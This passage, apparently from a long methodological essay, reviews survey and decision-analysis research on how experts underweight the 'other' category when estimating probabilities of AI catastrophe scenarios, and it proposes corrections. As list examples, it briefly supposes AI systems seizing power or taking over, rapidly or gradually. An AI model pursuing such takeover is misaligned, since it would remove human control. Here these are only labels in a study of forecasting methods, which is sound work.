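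Alternatively, suppose people add a near copy of A, and the extra line gets a weight of 10 in addition to A's 30. No cause has moved out of "other", but its share of the 100% falls because the total weight is larger.

| | No additions | C added | Near copy of A added | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with any copy | 45% | 37.5% | 52.2% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 26.1% | 20% |
| Everything else | 25% | 37.5% | 21.7% | 50% |

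Adding C closes half of the 25-point gap. The result is best judged by the total probability for everything outside A and B, because "other" alone falls from 25% to 12.5%, which an analyst might mistake for a worse estimate. Adding the near copy instead does widen the gap.

When people have just read a list of scenarios, there is a serious risk that they will suggest near copies of them. An expert who has read about an AI system that seizes power can easily come up with two AI systems that seize power together, and may consider this a new scenario. It seems safer to ask experts for scenarios before showing them any.

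### When thinking of examples feels hard

Asking for more causes can also lower the estimate for "other" when the causes are good. In the second experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, Ofir had some people generate more reasons for a failure than others did. The people who generated more gave "all other problems" a smaller share. They found the task harder and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that such problems were uncommon.

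This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the availability explanation, which predicts that having more examples in mind always raises the estimate. Russo and Kolzow had found that availability contributed to low estimates for "other", but availability can refer either to the causes a person recalls or to how easily they come to mind. Asking for a long list makes people recall more causes, but with more difficulty.

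Ofir's third and fourth experiments suggest that people who know relatively little about a subject rely more on how easy recall feels than on what they recall, and that the reverse is true of people who know more.

That is fairly good news for surveys of AI specialists, who should respond more like the second group. But a 2025 survey of AI experts found that many knew little about basic safety concepts, so a general sample of AI researchers would probably include both kinds of people. For the less knowledgeable ones, asking for ten scenarios could do more harm than asking for two. Survey designers could also let people stop whenever they like, and leave some time between this task and the estimates so that the effort is no longer fresh. Both ideas follow from Ofir's results, but he didn't test them on AI forecasts.

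### Answers that disappear when they aren't on the list

For decades, survey researchers have compared open questions, which people answer in their own words, with closed questions, which have them choose from a list. Most of this work has studied public opinion. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment in which Schuman and Presser asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job. Some people answered freely, and others chose from a card with five options.

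| | Open question | Closed question |
|---|---|---|
| Important work and a feeling of accomplishment (open version: stimulating work) | 21.3% | 59.1% |
| Chances for advancement (open version: opportunity for promotion) | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Pleasant or enjoyable work | 15.4% | not listed |
| Work conditions | 14.9% | not listed |
| Satisfaction, or liking the job | 17.0% | not listed |
| Any answer outside the five options | nearly 60% | 1% |

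The other three options on the card were high income, job security and short hours. Respondents gave the first two about equally often in both versions, and gave short hours somewhat less often in the open one.

The three unlisted answers in the table made up 47% of the answers people gave freely. When people were shown the card, hardly anyone gave these or any other unlisted answers. The card had no line for "something else", so giving an unlisted answer meant ignoring the instructions.

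Most of the missing answers seem to have gone to "accomplishment", which gained about 38 points, and "advancement", which gained about 15. Some people who would have said "satisfaction" may have decided that "a feeling of accomplishment" was close enough, much as Hirt and Castellan thought people might count a broken starter under "battery". Enjoyable work and good conditions fit less easily under "advancement", so reassignment is unlikely to explain everything.

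Schuman and Presser then improved the list using people's free answers. In the next experiments, even the new list covered only 58% of the answers to the open question, and the options that appeared in both versions of the question still received different shares. A list built from people's own answers can therefore leave out a lot, at least when the subject is as varied as what people want from work.

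A second experiment, reported by Schuman and Scott in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), did invite people to give answers that weren't listed. Respondents named what they considered the most important problem facing the United States. The closed question listed four problems that few people mention unprompted, including pollution and the quality of public schools. These four received 2.4% of the answers to the open question and 60% of those to the closed question. The share for everything else, including "don't know", fell from 97.6% to 40%.

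The invitation helped some people, but most still chose from the researchers' deliberately bad list. Up to 40% gave an answer that wasn't on this list, compared with only 1% for the job card. The invitation may explain this gap, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that it does.

These answers are choices rather than probabilities, so they can't go into the formula for the share transferred. Suppose someone values pleasant work slightly more than accomplishment. Asked freely, they name pleasant work, but when they see the card, they choose accomplishment. Their answer has changed completely, even if their values haven't. If they were dividing 100% instead, they could give pleasant work 35% and accomplishment 30%, and a missing line would have a smaller effect. The experiments are good evidence that people tend to stay within a list, but they don't show how many percentage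 points too few an AI expert would give "other".

### What an open question misses

Open answers are not necessarily more accurate than closed ones. In another of Schuman and Presser's comparisons, 61.5% of people chose "to think for themselves" from a list of things children should learn to prepare them for life, but only 4.6% mentioned it without a list. It seems unlikely that the other people who chose it had no real opinion. Without a list to remind them, some would probably have thought it too obvious to mention or expressed the idea in other words.

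AI experts might also leave out a scenario because it seems obvious. Many may skip nuclear war if they assume the researchers want something new. Answers to an open question reflect what people think is worth mentioning, which is related to, but not the same as, what they think is likely.

Kalton and Schuman add that Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence in favour of well-constructed lists. When such a list and an open question gave different results, the closed answers were sometimes better for classifying people and for showing how their opinions related to other characteristics. The form of the question can also affect those relationships. In the first job experiment, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from the card, but the open answers showed no such difference.

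Open and closed questions can produce similar results. *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?* (Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel, 2020) cites a 2003 online experiment in which both produced similar rankings of the most important problems facing the internet. It also cites a mental health study in which open questions produced more detail but more people skipped them. In the paper's own data on German non-voters, between 4% and 8% gave no answer to an open question about their reasons, compared with about 1% or less for the closed question before it. A survey of busy specialists might have more skipped answers, since describing a scenario takes longer than giving a reason for not voting.

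A coder also has to sort the free answers into categories and may misread what people meant, as Rosenfeld Media warns in an account of Schuman and Presser's experiments. If an expert writes "AI undermines democracy", the coder has to decide whether this is misuse, a slow loss of human influence, or a new scenario. That decision affects how much seems to be missing from the original list.

### Imagining that the failure has already happened

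A designer can also ask people why a project did fail instead of why it might fail, so that they only have to consider how it failed and don't also have to judge whether it will.

In hindsight, an event is normally both in the past and known to have happened. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington tested these two factors separately in *Back to the Future* (1989). People gave more reasons for an event when they could treat it as certain, but whether it was set in the past or the future mattered little.

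They measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct or whether people's probabilities became more accurate. Later accounts have blurred this distinction, including the psychologist Gary Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), which described the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly. A person who lists 13 reasons instead of 10 has listed 30% more, but all three extra reasons could be wrong.

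Klein's premortem is a practical version of the same idea. Before a team carries out a plan, its members imagine that it has failed badly, and each writes down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, and found that it reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. Confidence is closer to a probability than a count of reasons is, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the experiment had no real epidemic to compare with their answers.

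People can miss causes when they explain an event in advance, as Silber and colleagues' figures on the 2013 German election show. Before the election, interviewers asked people who didn't intend to vote what their most important reason was. Afterwards, they asked a separate sample of people who hadn't voted. Circumstances such as illness or lack of time made up 10.0% of the reasons before the election and 26.5% after it. Complaints that politicians and parties care only about themselves fell from 30.4% to 10.5%.

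Better foresight wouldn't have removed the whole difference, because different people answered the two surveys, and someone who fell ill on election day had probably planned to vote. Silber and colleagues also note that people may invent a respectable reason after the fact. Still, a researcher who listed causes from the earlier answers would have underrepresented ordinary mishaps. Experts who write about AI catastrophes may similarly neglect accidents, since a system with hostile goals makes a better story.

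The 2020 AI survey used part of this method by telling respondents to assume that an AI catastrophe had happened. This gave them the certainty that Mitchell and colleagues think is what helps. But the survey showed them five explanations along with this instruction, so they didn't have to think of their own before assigning probabilities.

### Collecting scenarios before showing a list

Together, these findings suggest a survey in three stages. First, each expert reads a definition of the catastrophe, imagines that it has happened, and writes down a few ways it could have come about, without seeing any list. Next, the researchers combine the answers and merge duplicates. Finally, the experts divide 100% among the combined scenarios and a final "other" category.

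Surveys don't usually work this way. Saeri and colleagues let six experts try out their severity scale and then changed its thresholds, but they used an existing list of risks. This connected the results to a large literature and left time for the many other questions. But the survey's experts already saw one another's comments between rounds, so a first round without a list could have collected scenarios and shared them in the same way.

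Techniques from health surveys might help each expert name more causes. Kalton and Schuman report that Cannell and his colleagues had respondents read instructions to think carefully and take their time, hear from the interviewer whether their answers were detailed enough, and sign a promise to do their best. Together, the three techniques raised the number of items in answers to open questions by about a fifth. Making a question longer without adding to its content also led people to report more health problems. AI experts would have to imagine events that haven't happened rather than remember their own experiences, so the gain could be larger or smaller for them.

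Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, class the omission of important variables among the biases that are difficult to correct. They recommend prompting people for more possibilities, asking for extreme or unusual scenarios, and working with groups. They base this advice partly on experiments and partly on analysts' descriptions of their own practice. Asking for unusual scenarios is a sensible way to find them, but the stranger ones shouldn't appear as examples beside "other", because they could lower the probability experts assign to it.

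A group of experts can name far more scenarios than any one member. If each expert independently has a 5% chance of mentioning a particular scenario, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, with ten experts, and about 98% with 75, the number who answered the 2020 survey. Real experts aren't independent, since they read the same essays and go to the same conferences, so experts from different fields and countries should help more than the same number of similar ones. Saeri and colleagues recruited people from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America.

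The Good–Turing estimate can show when to stop asking experts for more scenarios. If experts mention scenarios 300 times in total and 30 scenarios come up exactly once, the chance that the next mention will be new is roughly 30/300, or 10%. This measures how much more the same kind of expert could add. It doesn't estimate how likely an unlisted catastrophe is, because a scenario that nobody in the field has imagined is never counted.

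Researchers will also have to settle disputes about how to describe the combined scenarios. Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore’s “What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)”*, recalls a survey about using animals from pounds in medical research. He agreed to run it only if an opponent of the practice helped write the questions. The two sides resolved most of their disagreements, and where they couldn't, Schuman gave each version to part of the sample. The wording clearly mattered in one case but hardly at all in the other. AI researchers who disagree about whether "loss of control" is one scenario or three could settle the dispute by giving each version to part of their sample.

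When experts are asked for probabilities, they should see the combined list with no numbers filled in. Saeri and colleagues carried each expert's earlier answers forward to save time, which was reasonable because their list stayed the same. If a survey adds scenarios between rounds, old answers that already total 100% leave nothing for the new scenarios unless the expert lowers the earlier numbers, and people tend to adjust too little from a number they have already written. The "other" line also has to stay, since even the improved list of job preferences missed 42% of the answers people gave to an open question.

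The evidence for these stages is uneven. Dubé-Rioux and Russo's study of managers is the most direct test of asking professionals to add causes to a fault tree, and Ofir's experiments measured how generating reasons changes the share given to "other". Mitchell and colleagues tested imagined certainty, but only for its effect on the reasons people gave. Survey researchers have repeatedly compared open questions with lists. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) draws on their work to recommend starting with open questions and testing a lot. The full sequence remains only a recommendation for AI risk, because nobody appears to have tested whether it changes experts' probabilities.

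Such a test would need three randomly chosen groups of experts. The first would receive the five scenarios from 2020 and "other". The second would write down scenarios of their own before seeing the same six lines. The third would receive the five scenarios, the most common additions from an earlier round, and "other". The researchers would compare the total each group gave to everything outside the original five. If the second group gave more than the first, writing down scenarios raised the total even though the list was the same. If only the third group gave more, either the experts needed to see the extra scenarios in print, or simply having more lines raised the total.

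## Regrouping the list and correcting the numbers

Even after experts add their own scenarios, the list still ends in "other", and its layout still affects the answers. Researchers can arrange the same possibilities differently, or keep the question as it is and adjust the answers afterwards.

### Splitting "other" and asking again

One check has the same expert estimate the probability of "other" twice. The expert first gives a single figure. The researcher then splits "other" into parts, such as accidents, conflicts between institutions, and routes to failure that nobody has described yet, and asks for a figure for each. The expert compares the sum of these with the first figure, then keeps one of the two or chooses a number in between.

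Suppose an expert gives "other" 10% when it is one of six lines, and 25% in total when it is split into three lines out of eight. Part of the rise may come from the extra lines alone, because the equal share for "other" rises 20.8 points, from 1/6 to 3/8. If λ, the strength of the pull toward equal shares, is 0.3, that adds about 6 points, so an expert who thought of nothing new would still go from 10% to about 16%. The remaining 9 points most likely come from scenarios that the split brought to mind.

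The last step can help separate the two causes. An expert who can name the scenario that made them raise the figure has a reason to keep the higher total. If they can't name one, the extra lines are the more likely cause. The researcher could also split a named scenario, such as misuse, into three lines and see whether its total rises by as much.

The main drawback is that earlier answers influence later ones. An expert who has just written 10% may simply choose three parts that add up to 10%. The project report on Grantome calls it "logical carryover" when people use their previous answers and the laws of probability to calculate the next one. Their answers then look consistent even though they haven't reconsidered anything.

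### Does breaking a judgment into parts make it more accurate?

Decision analysts often use decomposition, which means breaking a hard judgment into easier ones and recombining the answers. Robert Clemen, who co-wrote the work on equal shares, reviews the evidence in a chapter of *Decision Modeling and Behavior in Complex and Uncertain Environments*, edited by Kugler, Smith and colleagues. He reports that Hora and colleagues found decomposition could improve people's probability estimates, and that he and his own colleagues found something similar when they combined several experts' judgments.

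These studies' results are encouraging, but they don't transfer easily to a catch-all. An engineer can break "the reactor loses cooling" into the chance that the main pump fails and the chance that the backup then fails too, and multiply them to get the full probability of losing cooling. But splitting "other" always leaves a smaller "other", which the expert has to judge in the same way as before.

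Montibeller and von Winterfeldt think decomposition easily corrects some errors, such as ignoring how common something is in general, because people accept the logic once they see it. But they put the tendency to give every event a similar probability among the biases that resist logic, decomposition and training. So decomposition may help an expert remember more without removing the pull toward equal probabilities.

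### Asking "listed or unlisted" first

A different design puts the catch-all first. The expert estimates the chance that the catastrophe came from outside the list, then divides the remaining probability among the named scenarios. If the expert gives "unlisted" 40% and assigns misuse a quarter of the remaining 60%, misuse gets 15%.

This format is attractive because experts no longer have to divide 100% between "other" and five vivid descriptions. But the first question has only two answers, so the equal share is 50%. With a λ of 0.3, someone who believes the probability of "other" is 40% will answer 15 + 28 = 43%, compared with 33% on a list of six lines. Someone who believes it is 10% will answer 15 + 7 = 22%, compared with 12%. If the pull is equally strong in both formats, the two-way question gives an answer closer to the expert's belief than the six-line list does only when that belief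 is above one third.

The two-way question may also produce a more accurate number without helping the expert think of any missing scenarios. Suppose that "other" should get 43%, but the expert overlooks so many hidden scenarios that their belief is only 25%. The pull toward 50% raises the answer to 32.5%. This is closer to 43%, but an analyst who later removes the pull will be back at 25%.

The question's wording also matters. If it mentions only "one of the scenarios on the list", both the listed side and "other" are general descriptions, and support theory suggests that experts may give less weight to both. Printing the five names next to the question gives the listed side an advantage again.

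*To Buy or How Much to Buy?* examines a similar change of order in purchases and donations. A charity can show "No thanks", three sums of money and "Other amount" together, or it can first ask whether people want to give and then how much. Refusal is one of five options in the first version and one of two in the second, so a bias toward equal shares would make refusals more common in the second. "No thanks" resembles "other" here because the rest of the list is more specific. The comparison is loose, though, because donors are making a choice rather than judging a probability as AI experts do.

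Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend estimating probabilities in stages like this, but they also recommend avoiding splits in which one side is far more likely than the other. These recommendations conflict when "other" is small, because an expert who expects it to be about 5% faces a split of 19 to 1. The researcher could start with a more even split, such as between AI systems acting against people's wishes and everything else, and separate out "other" at the second stage.

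They also suggest that experts rank the events and then judge ratios between them, instead of distributing points. An expert might rank "other" second and call it three times as likely as the last scenario. This may weaken the pull toward equal shares, because the expert has no fixed total to divide. The method doesn't help with hidden scenarios, because support theory's discount lowers the ratio itself.

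### Fox and Clemen's practical advice

Fox and Clemen divide the judgment into three stages, each with its own errors. The expert first works out what each category means, then weighs the evidence for it, and finally expresses the result as a probability.

According to Clemen's chapter in Kugler and colleagues, ordinary good practice already helps with the first two stages. The analyst can define each category with the expert to prevent ambiguity, and can have the expert explain their reasoning in full so that they rely less on whatever comes to mind first. On an AI questionnaire, the definitions would have to cover borderline cases, such as a war that begins when an AI system misreads a radar signal. The expert would also have to give reasons for their "other" estimate, the one people are most likely to fill in without giving any.

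The third stage is harder because people don't seem to notice the pull toward equal shares or correct it by reflection, so a warning at the top of the questionnaire is unlikely to be enough. Among other measures, Fox and Clemen suggest dividing the possibilities in more than one way and asking about each version.

Clemen also points out that asking for frequencies instead of probabilities requires a group of similar cases to count. That group is hard to define for a failure in an entirely new reactor design, and the same is true for an AI catastrophe.

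### Why averaging two lists reduces the bias only partly

Suppose an expert answers both the six-line list and the two-way question, and the analyst averages the two figures for "other". With a λ of 0.3, the results are:

| Underlying belief | Six lines | Two-way question | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 22% | 17% | 7 points too high |
| 30% | 26% | 36% | 31% | 1 point too high |
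| 60% | 47% | 57% | 52% | 8 points too low |

The error of the average follows from the equal-share formula:

error = λ × (average of the two equal shares − underlying belief)

The average of 16.7% and 50% is 33.3%. Averaging therefore moves the point toward which the answers are pulled, without weakening the pull. The bias disappears only if the expert's belief is 33.3%, and the analyst doesn't know that belief in advance.

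Still, the average is never further off than the worse of the two answers, which is useful when the analyst can't tell which list is better. Averaging works best when an equal share for "other" is well below any plausible belief on one list and well above any plausible belief on the second list.

Some evidence for the general approach comes from a related task. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, had people estimate how strongly pairs of variables were correlated, using several methods. Averaging one person's estimates from different methods could bring them closer to the truth. Averaging can help because different methods have different errors, but two lists of scenarios may both leave out the same thing, and averaging over lists can't restore a scenario that the expert never thinks of.

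The researcher can also give the lists to different people. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend using experts with different starting points to counter anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial number. If each expert is randomly assigned one of the two lists, nobody can copy an earlier answer. But each list then gets answers from only half the experts, and the researcher can correct the group's average but not any one person's answer.

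### Cancelling the pull by subtraction

Clemen and Ulu found a way to make the pull cancel out. It relies on yes-or-no questions about single events and pairs of events.

Take a numerical example. An expert believes that the hottest day of next summer has a 20% chance of staying below 30°C, a 50% chance of reaching between 30°C and 35°C, and a 30% chance of going above 35°C. Each question has two answers, so the equal share is always 50%. With a λ of 0.2, every answer is 10 points plus 80% of the belief:

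| Event | Belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30°C | 20% | 26% |
| 30°C to 35°C | 50% | 50% |
| Above 35°C | 30% | 34% |
| Below 35°C | 70% | 66% |
| 30°C or above | 80% | 74% |

The first three answers add up to 110%. Instead of using them directly, the analyst works out an indirect probability for each range by subtracting one answer from another:

- below 30°C: 66 − 50 = 16 ("below 35°C" minus "30°C to 35°C")
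- 30°C to 35°C: 66 − 26 = 40 ("below 35°C" minus "below 30°C")
- above 35°C: 74 − 50 = 24 ("30°C or above" minus "30°C to 35°C")

Every answer contains the same 10 points from the pull, so subtraction removes them and leaves 80% of each belief, for a total of 80. Dividing each figure by 0.8 gives the expert's original beliefs of 20%, 50% and 30%, without the analyst needing to know λ.

The method can be checked by calculating the middle range a second way, as 74 − 34 = 40. The two results should agree, a property called interior additivity. In an earlier experiment by Wu and Gonzalez, indirect probabilities for the same event tended to agree closely, whichever second event was used, while people's direct answers were substantially different.

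Clemen and Ulu tested the correction as well as the model, and found that the adjusted probabilities depended less on how the possibilities were divided. They call this evidence preliminary. The correction also adds noise, because subtracting one answer from another combines their random errors. If each answer is typically off by 5 points, the difference between them is typically off by about 7, and the division then makes the error slightly larger. For a catch-all of 5% or 10%, that error could be larger than the correction.

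### Estimating the bias in online surveys

An analyst who interviews experts in person can notice when they are repeating themselves. An online survey offers no such chance, which is why Prava, Clemen, Hobbs and Kenney, in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, modelled the influence of earlier answers along with the pull toward equal shares. They treat each answer as a weighted average of four numbers, plus random error:

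- the expert's underlying belief
- the equal share
- the expert's previous answer
- the answer that would follow logically from earlier ones

Suppose the weights are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and the expert from the last example has given 26% to the lowest range and 50% to the middle one. For the next question, on temperatures above 35°C, the expert's belief is 30%, the equal share is 50%, the previous answer is 50%, and the earlier answers imply 100 − 26 − 50 = 24%. The expert will answer 18 + 10 + 5 + 2.4 = 35.4%. An analyst who knows the weights can subtract the last three terms and divide the remaining 18 by 0.6 to recover the belief of 30%.

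The analyst can't estimate the weights from one answer, so the survey asks about the same quantity in several groupings. The underlying beliefs have to be consistent across these questions, and a statistical fit finds the beliefs and weights that best reproduce all the answers. With six categories, there are five independent beliefs and three independent weights, so each expert has to answer more than eight questions about a single subject. Assuming the same weights for everyone would shorten the survey but would ignore differences between experts.

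Prava and colleagues applied the model to two data sets. According to the Grantome report, changing the layout and order of the questions could reduce the biases but not eliminate them. The researchers therefore recommend statistical correction even for a carefully designed survey. They also suggest a modest use for it: running an analysis with both the stated and the corrected probabilities to see whether the conclusion changes.

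It is less clear that the corrected figures are more accurate. The same project developed a separate correction for experts whose ranges are too narrow, and tested it on predictions of how well buildings hold heat. The researchers compared the adjusted ranges with real outcomes and found that the ranges had improved. The report describes using the corrections for equal shares and carryover to recover people's beliefs, but it describes no comparable check against outcomes.

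### Corrections that don't reach zero

The equal-share formula can turn a small answer, such as 5% on a six-line list, into a belief of exactly 0%. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) replaces the weighted average with a model in which people want to report something close to what they believe, but also prefer to remain noncommittal by spreading their probability fairly evenly.

The usual model of this trade-off treats the reported probabilities as proportional to people's beliefs raised to a power k between 0 and 1. If k is 1, people report what they believe, and if it is 0, they give every option an equal share. To recover the beliefs, an analyst raises each reported probability to the power 1/k and rescales the results to total 100%.

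With a k of 0.7 and five equally likely named scenarios, a reported 25% for "other" becomes 29%, the same as under the equal-share formula with a λ of 0.3. But a reported 5% becomes about 3%, while the equal-share formula gives 0%. The 3% seems more sensible, since few experts who write 5% are certain that a list is complete. The paper applies the model to existing experimental data, which shows that the model can be used, but not that it suits AI experts.

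### Using the corrections on named scenarios

Clemen and Ulu designed their methods for numerical quantities, as did Prava and colleagues. Temperature ranges, for example, don't overlap, they cover every possibility, and two neighbouring ranges combine into one with a simple name. Lists of AI scenarios have none of these advantages.

An analyst would first have to define the scenarios so that each catastrophe belongs to exactly one of them. If war and misuse overlap, their combined probability should be less than the sum of the two, and subtracting the probability of one from the combined probability understates the other. Researchers could, for instance, classify each catastrophe by the earliest cause in the sequence, and test this rule on a few examples before the survey.

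Experts may also find the combined questions hard to picture. To find "other" indirectly, the analyst has to ask for the chance of "misuse or anything not on the list". Under support theory, experts may give such a pair less weight than the total they would give its members separately. Suppose misuse gets 20% and "other" should get 25%, but experts give the pair 40% instead of 45%. Subtracting misuse's 20% then leaves "other" with only 20%, so the correction introduces a five-point error.

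A more basic problem is that both methods recover what an expert believes, including any mistakes. The analyst would have to add a term for hidden possibilities, and rearranging the same list can't show how large that term should be. To estimate it, the analyst would have to give some experts a list that names scenarios left off the other experts' list, as in the pruning experiments.

### Experts who divide the subject differently

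So far, the researcher has chosen the categories. Bordley (2009), in *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*, observes that experts often think about the same problem in different ways. Forcing them all to use one list could make their answers less informative, so he developed a method for combining probabilities from experts who use different categories.

Averaging experts' probabilities for "other" is meaningless if the category covers different scenarios for each expert. Suppose one expert gives 30% to a rapid AI takeover, 30% to a gradual one and 40% to "other". A second gives 40% to any AI takeover, 20% to war, 20% to misuse and 20% to "other". The average for "other" is 30%, but the first expert's "other" includes war and misuse and the second expert's doesn't.

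A simple solution is to start with the division both experts made. The first gives an AI takeover 60% and the second gives it 40%, so the average is 50%, leaving 50% for everything else. Only the second expert divided the remainder, giving a third of it to "other". Applying that fraction to the averaged remainder gives "other" about 17%. This calculation is cruder than Bordley's, which updates the beliefs of the person receiving the advice, but it keeps the detail each expert provided.

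Experts may also leave some lines blank, as the 2020 AI survey allowed. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* extends ordinary averaging to people who skip events or give inconsistent answers. Its method predicted better than rival methods on real forecasting data. The method could make that survey's averages consistent, but consistent answers can still assign too little probability to "other".

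### Ranges instead of single numbers

An expert who doesn't know how to divide the possibilities could give a range for "other". Smithson and Segale found in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* that ranges are biased too, but that some people widened theirs when the suggested categories conflicted with the correct ones, so that the range covered both answers. Someone unsure whether to treat "other" as one of six categories or one of two might answer "17% to 50%".

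Such an answer is more honest than 33%, and it shows the analyst that the layout matters. But the participants were ordinary people, and only some of them answered this way, so the list may still have influenced someone who gives a narrow range. A funder who needs one number may also take the midpoint, which brings back the averaging problem.

*How Many Alternatives?* considers letting the decision determine the categories when the list is incomplete or people disagree about how to divide it. If a funder is choosing between research on named scenarios and a search for new ones, "listed or unlisted" is a natural division. If the choice is between technical work and diplomacy, it makes more sense to group scenarios by what could prevent them. This gives the analyst a reason to choose one list over another, but the answers will still depend on that choice.

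Nobody appears to have tested any of these designs on the "other" line of a list of named scenarios. The table gives the closest evidence for each design.

| Design | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split "other", ask again and reconcile | Tested on a related task: breaking other judgments into parts | Experts may make the parts match their first answer |
| Ask "listed or unlisted" first | Only recommended, although researchers have studied a similar sequence in purchases | Pull toward 50% |
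| Rank scenarios, then judge ratios | Only recommended | Hidden scenarios still lose weight |
| Average several groupings | Tested on a related task: averaging several estimates of a correlation | More questions or more experts |
| Subtract answers (Clemen and Ulu) | Tested on a related task: numerical quantities, with preliminary results | Random errors add up |
| Estimate the bias and remove it (Prava and colleagues) | Tested on a related task: numerical quantities | More than eight answers per expert for six categories |
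| Model a preference for even answers | Tested on a related task: existing experimental data | Requires an estimate of k |
| Combine experts with different categories (Bordley) | Only recommended | Each expert's "other" covers different scenarios |
| Ask for ranges | Tested on a related task: ordinary people's judgments | No single number to use |
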